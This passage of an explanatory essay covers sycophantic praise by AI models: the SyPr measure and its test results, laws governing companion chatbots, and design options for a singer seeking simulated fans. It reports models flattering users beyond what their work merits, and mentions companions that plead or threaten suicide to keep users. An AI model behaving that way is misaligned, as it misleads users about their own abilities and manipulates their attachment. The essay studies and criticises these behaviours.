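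### How much praise is too much?

*Sycophantic Praise*, a June 2026 paper led by Daniel Vennemeyer, offers a way of doing this. It starts from the observation that whether praise is excessive depends on the context. Saying "great job" for an easy sum is normal with a five-year-old but flattery with an engineer.

Their measure, SyPr, first scores the praise in a reply. Sentence by sentence, a language model marks praise of the person, the process or the result and rates its strength. "That's correct" scores low and "an exceptionally insightful observation" scores high. The sum of the scores for each type is the observed praise, P.

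The next step is to estimate how much praise the user had earned. Let V be the quality of her contribution, from 0 to 1, and E the quality one would expect from someone like her. Warranted praise is

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The better she does compared with expectations, the more praise she has earned, up to a ceiling of α. The researchers chose the constants to fit 1,000 replies that two of them had labelled by hand. Excess praise is then max(0, P − W), so a reply that praises too little scores zero. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three types.

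Suppose three people upload equally good recordings, with V at 0.5, and each gets praise worth 0.9. With invented constants of α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 4, the results are:

| Singer | Expected quality | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Joan | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| A professional | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

This seems right for encouragement but less suitable for someone who wants to know how good she is. A festival organiser won't rate Joan more highly for exceeding expectations. If an artificial fan says "wonderful" but means "wonderful for somebody who works in a lettings office", the measure might count the praise as earned, while Joan hears only "wonderful".

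The researchers tested four models on 13,200 prompts, each combining an invented user, something the user had written and a way of asking. The users' writing included answers to maths, chemistry and economics questions, moral arguments, and statements that sound deep but mean very little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Half of the prompts ended with "What do you think?"

| Model | Replies with excess praise | Without the question | With "What do you think?" |
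|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The two halves were the same size, so GPT-5.4's overall figure should be about 11 per cent, and one of its three numbers is probably a misprint. All four models flattered more often when asked for an opinion.

The amount of overpraise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude overpraised 0.3 per cent of chemistry answers and 41.9 per cent of moral arguments, while GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9 per cent of the moral arguments. The models also barely adjusted their praise to what the work deserved. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about two-hundredfold from the least deserving tenth of cases to the most deserving, but the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The models mostly overpraised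 by calling ordinary work insightful or sophisticated. Singing, like moral argument, has no answer key, so Joan's singing is probably the kind of work that models flatter most, though the researchers didn't test music.

SyPr's rankings match human judgments fairly well. It ranked a reply the authors had judged excessive above one they hadn't about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. With labels from two schoolteachers who had never seen the method, SyPr's figure was 84 per cent. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other and less with the authors, which suggests that a fair amount of what counts as excessive is a matter of taste. SyPr's estimate of excess in Claude's replies to moral arguments was also higher than the estimate from human labels (41.9 against 29.6 per cent), so its percentages are rough.

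Both companies have since released newer models, and the test used single replies from general assistants rather than months of conversation with a companion. In a fame game, the measure would also have to identify whom the praise is for. A crowd screaming for Delphine would score very badly if the software treated Delphine's triumphs as Joan's.

### Which laws cover artificial lovers and fans?

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't. Every operator must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps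 against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that she should take a break. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for her losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

This clearly covers Joan's artificial partner. Whether it covers her fans is less clear, because SB 243 exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss things like mental health or sex. The bots in Hype Simulator can't hold a conversation, so they are surely outside the law. Status is presented as a game, but its characters remember the player, send private messages and answer whatever she writes, so a court might well treat some of them as companions.

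An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. It would have mattered most to games that simulate fame, where a post may unpredictably get ten likes or ten thousand.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and it requires that users of any age be reminded at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Its definition is narrower, because a companion has to remember the user, ask emotional questions without prompting and keep up a conversation about personal matters. An attentive artificial boyfriend does all of this, but a simulated crowd of fans typing "I love you!!" mostly doesn't.

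China has had rules for human-like AI services in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers:

- couldn't make it a design goal to replace users' social lives or get them addicted
- had to watch for dependence and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use
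- had to let users leave easily, which would rule out the companions that plead
- needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor

Chinese regulators often revise a draft before it takes effect, so these provisions show their aims more reliably than the exact duties companies now have. Those aims go well beyond California's. The draft also fits simulated fame better, because its definition is based on emotional interaction and doesn't require a lasting relationship with any one character. It could cover an adoring crowd whose members have personalities, but not a follower count alone.

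The European Union's AI Act covers even more systems but requires less of companies. Since August 2026, they have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies to simulated fans as well as simulated lovers, and Status would comply easily. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of people's age or disability, where these distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave. It would be much harder to apply to one that praises its user every evening, because somebody would have to show significant harm.

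Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale of fake followers and similar signs of influence if the seller knew or should have known they were fake, and if buyers can use them to misrepresent their importance for a commercial purpose. Joan could look at a million bots all evening without breaking this rule, but if she bought fake followers for her public profile to get a paid festival slot, she and the seller could both be in breach. The rule protects the festival organiser and the singers competing with her.

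| Rule | Artificial partner | Feed of talking fans, as in Status | Bare follower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes | Possibly | No |
| New York companion law | Usually | Probably not | No |
| China's December 2025 draft | Yes | Probably | No |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| US rule on fake influence | No | Only if it helps mislead others commercially | Same |

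These laws also do little for users when the company behind their companion fails. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, once worth more than a billion dollars, had declared bankruptcy. TechSpot reported the following month that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. It says the service will continue and that it will transfer users' data, except the accounts and data of those under 18.

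An adult may therefore keep her companion but find that a company she never chose owns two years of her most private conversations, while a seventeen-year-old may lose the companion altogether. China's draft at least required providers to give notice before closing a service. Developers could do more by letting users export a character, or by designing it to matter less to them.

### Six ways to answer Joan

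Within these rules, a developer still has many ways to respond when Joan asks for a devoted partner and fans who adore her singing.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Joan's time, and the company from blame | A harmless pleasure, and perhaps her trust if it comes with a lecture |
| Sincere-sounding praise | Her mood that evening | Her judgement of her own singing, and her reason to practise |
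| Labelled fiction | Her grasp of what is real | Any sense that the praise is for her |
| A timed game | The rest of her evening | Depth, and some of the company's income |
| Honest coaching | Her chance of deserving admiration | Comfort, and possibly her confidence |
| Introduction to human listeners | Her chance of real esteem | Other people's time, and the risk that they don't like her |

Refusing to simulate a partner makes more sense than refusing to simulate fans. A general assistant that declines to become a user's girlfriend avoids an attachment it can't properly look after. But Joan may just go to an app with looser rules, and a company that refuses even half an hour of Delphine has prevented very little.

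Sincere-sounding praise is the easiest of the six to build, because training on users' ratings tends to produce it anyway. It's also the only one that both companies' rules discourage unless Joan has explicitly asked for it. Even if she has, Anthropic's honesty rules seem to exclude it outside a game.

Labelled fiction works only if the app keeps the fiction away from Joan's actual singing, which a label at the top of the screen doesn't do. A better method is to have the fans react to events in the story, such as Delphine's sold-out tour, and to send any uploaded recording to a separate coach outside the game. The fans would then never assess Joan's voice. This might disappoint her, since it removes the part of the fantasy she cares about most.

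A timer protects Joan only if she can't buy more time in a weak moment. Status sells more playing time to anyone who reaches its daily limit, while Hype Simulator's fifteen-minute limit was real but unpopular. A reasonable compromise might let Joan set the limit herself in the morning and delay any change until the next day.

Models tend to overpraise anything without a right answer, which would make their coaching worse. Asking "What do you think?" adds to the problem, so the app could instead play the coach two recordings, without saying which is Joan's newest, and ask which has the steadier pitch. The developer could also check the coach's judgments against those of singing teachers before release. Even an accurate coach might lead Joan to stop singing, if she learns that she's unlikely ever to win a competition. How the coach tells her matters, but it shouldn't hide this if she asks.

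Human listeners would take more of a singer's time than simulated ones. An app could have amateur singers listen to each other, with each hearing one song for every listener she gets. If Joan wanted twenty listeners for a three-minute song, she would spend an hour listening to other people's songs, and for all sixty of her recordings she would spend sixty hours. Some users would let the songs play while they made dinner, and others would use bots to do their listening. The app could reduce this by asking each listener to say something specific about the second verse, or it could instead tell Joan which nearby folk clubs have room for another singer on Thursday. Either way, some listeners would probably find her boring.
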